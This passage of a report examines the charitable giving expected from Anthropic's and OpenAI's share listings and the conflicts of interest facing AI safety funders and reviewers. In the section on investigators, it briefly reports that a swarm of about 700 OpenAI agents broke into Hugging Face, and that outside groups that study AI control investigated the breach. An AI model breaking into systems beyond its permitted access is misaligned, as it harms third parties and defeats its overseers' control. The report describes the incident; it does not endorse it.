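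Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, adding three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff and one for each given by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, the match could add $53 billion, and a new Public Benefit Fund would hold $80 billion. TechCrunch used a price of about $95 a share, and the table converts these figures to the offer price.

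| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who held the shares in late November 2026 | What could reduce or delay the giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders | They can change their minds |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic, or a company it owns | No public timetable for spending |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Mostly the staff | Limits on sales; staff may not follow through |
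| Company match | $46 billion | Anthropic, in reserve | It depends on staff giving first |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | Perhaps $2 billion | A nonprofit | No public plan for spending |

If none of these categories overlap, they add up to about $250 billion. Hardly any of it had reached a working charity by the time of the listing.

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would receive 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rose by half, starting at a share price of $124.50. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

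The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, which lets it pay people directly as well as give to nonprofits. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic had not yet said who would govern the fund, who could apply or when it would pay out. Moving shares into the fund therefore commits the company to much less than giving them to an independent foundation would.

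The fund may not do much for AI safety either. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) says that Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving. The only purpose Anthropic has described in any detail is helping workers affected by AI, for which it has already committed $200 million.

### From pledges to grants

The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS points out. The seven founders have a reason to keep them, since breaking a famous promise would hurt their reputations, but a charity can't borrow against the pledges.

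Anthropic's founders have one less reason than most entrepreneurs to delay giving away their shares. Entrepreneurs often hold on to shares to keep control of their companies. At Anthropic, one special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, and a majority of the founders decides how to cast them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders could therefore give away 80 percent of their equity and still run the company. Just after the listing, Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about 3.37 million shares, 1.4 percent of what each owned, to the underwriters for around $280 million.

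Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, the Associated Press reported in a story on KSL. Some could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and more shares will become available in stages as the company announces earnings.

Even then, many will probably give first to a donor-advised fund, an account that lets a donor take the tax deduction now and choose charities later. These accounts hold over $300 billion in the United States and pay out about a quarter of it a year, according to Fortune (2026). Berger puts the rate nearer 20 percent. At that rate, and with no investment growth, an account still holds half its money after three years. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who debated Berger in July, objects that some people give nothing for decades, which can't be seen from the average, and nobody publishes figures for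 individual accounts. The law sets no minimum payout, and the firms that run the accounts earn fees on the money that stays in them.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is the other large expected source of money. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May. Unlike an individual donor, who can decide not to give, the foundation must remain a charity, but it can still choose how fast to give.

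In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience work, which deals with the new problems that more capable AI will bring. The plans include AI model safety and preparation for biological threats, but it is unclear how much money either will receive. The foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its life sciences work, according to Fortune (2026).

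OpenAI had begun with a smaller and quite different programme. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, announced $50 million for AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity. The foundation then promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than 0.5% of Ransohoff's estimate of its wealth.

The OpenAI Foundation has an obvious conflict of interest because it pays for safety research while owning a quarter of OpenAI. Critics who spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy compared OpenAI's restructuring with the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Regulators let those insurers become for-profit businesses only after their charitable assets had gone to separately governed foundations, such as the California Endowment. The OpenAI Foundation instead appoints the company's board, and most of the foundation's directors also sit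 on that board. This gives the foundation power over safety decisions that no outside funder has, but its directors would have to be unusually brave to fund research that threatened the value of its endowment.

### Forty billion dollars a year

Ransohoff estimated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger accepted her numbers as roughly right. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the record of his debate with Reich, he explains the assumptions:

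*$400 billion of assets × 10% spent each year = $40 billion a year*

He compared this to about five Gates Foundations, or to the American foreign aid that the Trump administration cut in 2025. It would still add less than 7 percent to the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025.

Berger called both inputs highly uncertain. The first depends on the price of two companies. The second, 10 percent a year, is twice what American law requires of private foundations, and Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. The total would be $20 billion a year at 5 percent and $6 billion at 1.5 percent. Under the projection, the OpenAI Foundation alone would give $22 billion a year, more than 20 times what it promised for 2026.

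Reich also thought the estimate could be too low. People who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years should see little point in a foundation that lasts for centuries. If they believe their forecasts, they will give quickly, because there may be fewer problems for money to solve later.

It is unclear how much of this money would go to safety. Even a twentieth of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, well above what Coefficient Giving was spending on AI in 2026. There would also have to be organisations able to use the money. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that deploying philanthropic money "is hard".

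### Spending before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving began to act as though much of this money would come. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 percent above the year before, according to Berger's annual letter. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That figure looks low, since the organization expected to spend over $1 billion on AI and had promised another $1 billion to GiveWell, though some of that money may go out after 2026.

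The largest change was Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, which rose from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called the increase a "one-off surge" and gave Coefficient Giving's growing expectations of future funding as the most notable reason. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) said GiveWell expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

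One of the first effects of AI wealth was much more money for malaria nets and vitamins. The reasoning is that if other donors will soon fill the best funding gaps, a funder should fill them now, while its money still makes a difference. Good Ventures could also afford the increase, since its assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023.

Open Philanthropy had relied on a similar forecast before FTX collapsed. The best pace of spending depends heavily on how certain such a forecast is. For example, suppose a donor has $2 billion to spend over two years, and returns are logarithmic. With no other donors, the best plan is to spend $1 billion a year. If a newcomer is certain to add $2 billion in the second year, the donor should spend everything in the first. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, the best amount for the first year falls to about $1.2 billion, so spending everything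 early is justified only when the windfall is nearly certain.

If the new donors never appear, some charities will have hired people for a surge in funding that nobody continues. But malaria nets will still have saved lives, and Coefficient Giving kept most of its wealth in reserve.

### Who pays the investigators

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits to analyse the breach: Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, and METR, which tests AI systems. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

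Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Governments have set up safety institutes but had trouble keeping staff, and Berger didn't think companies should regulate themselves. He also expected regulators to hire some of the people donors now pay.

Redwood had no obvious financial reason to be lenient toward OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna own no stake in the company, and their nonprofit gains if OpenAI's rival Anthropic does well. If anything, these interests might bias Redwood against OpenAI. But the investigators still depended on OpenAI to choose them and give them access to its records, and no outside grant can remove that dependence.

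A breach at Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence. Redwood's main funder gets most of its money from a couple whose charitable vehicle owns Anthropic shares. Karnofsky, who ran that funder for years, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. People who already distrusted Anthropic would have good reason to ask for another investigator, though none of this shows that Redwood would hold back.

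Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A crash in valuations could take the funding away, and the prospect of receiving it could discourage criticism before any crash.

The danger from a crash was still small in 2025. When Redwood got its grant, Moskovitz's fortune and his foundation with Tuna totaled roughly $21 billion, and the Anthropic stake was worth about 2 percent of that. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at SecureBio, also pointed out that charities could keep gifts of honestly earned shares after a crash, whereas FTX's estate reclaimed the Future Fund's grants. A charity that sells the shares immediately no longer depends on their price.

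One advantage of the link to share prices is that safety donors get richer when AI companies are growing fast, which is probably also when safety work is most urgent. If AI progress stalls and the money shrinks, the danger may shrink too.

Pressure on critics is a more serious problem. If a strict new law delayed Anthropic's models and cut its share price by 10 percent from the offer price, the pledges and funds in the table would lose about $25 billion, many times what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety in a year. Even if no donor made a threat, a charity campaigning for the law would notice that it could make its own donors poorer.

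Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her group wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and a refusal could equally reflect doubts about that plan. Transformer nevertheless wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would get little of the new money. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer and also supports Asterisk, as both disclose, so it funds some of the journalism about this problem.

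Berger responds that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He expects well under half of the new money to follow advice from organisations like his. Having many donors would help protect researchers, since one who offends a donor could turn to another. But it would help less than it might seem, because thousands of Anthropic employees all own the same stock, even if they disagree about everything else.

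Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviews by organisations with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's staff have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. A donation isn't a financial interest in the usual sense, so a reviewer could meet the standard and still depend on donations from Anthropic's employees to pay its own staff. To avoid this, a reviewer could refuse donations from the staff of any company it reviews, or a funder with no AI shares could pay for several years of its work in advance.

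### How longtermist the new donors are

Anthropic's founders have close ties to effective altruism. Ben Mann wrote a post in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Amodei now denies belonging to the movement. The philosopher Kathleen Stock, who doubts the donors' motives, repeats a former employee's account in *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026). The former employee said an interviewer at Anthropic asked him whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer.

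The rest of the staff have much weaker ties to effective altruism. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had taken the pledge, and Anthropic now employs about 5,300 people. Nearly 30 registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Anthropic says roughly half of its employees take part in donation matching, so most of the people who will give away shares have not publicly joined the movement, though some may share its views.

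Effective altruism isn't longtermism either. The Giving What We Can pledge doesn't mention future generations. A former White House official tried to show how strange Anthropic's people were by citing Amodei's 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, which called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Anyone choosing between health charities has to make that kind of judgment, and it concerns people alive today.

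The early gifts and plans cover several causes. A campaign against factory farming raised $2.3 million, some of it after its organisers held dinners at AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The US Treasury secretary said one of Anthropic's founders would donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the staff's money will go to AI safety and to organisations close to effective altruism.

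Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence about any of this. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, but companies that list their shares have to describe every serious risk. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

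Gifts to AI safety don't show that a donor is a longtermist, because people who care only about those alive today can support that work too. Grants for survival refuges, or for research on how to keep any one group from permanently imposing its values, would be better evidence.
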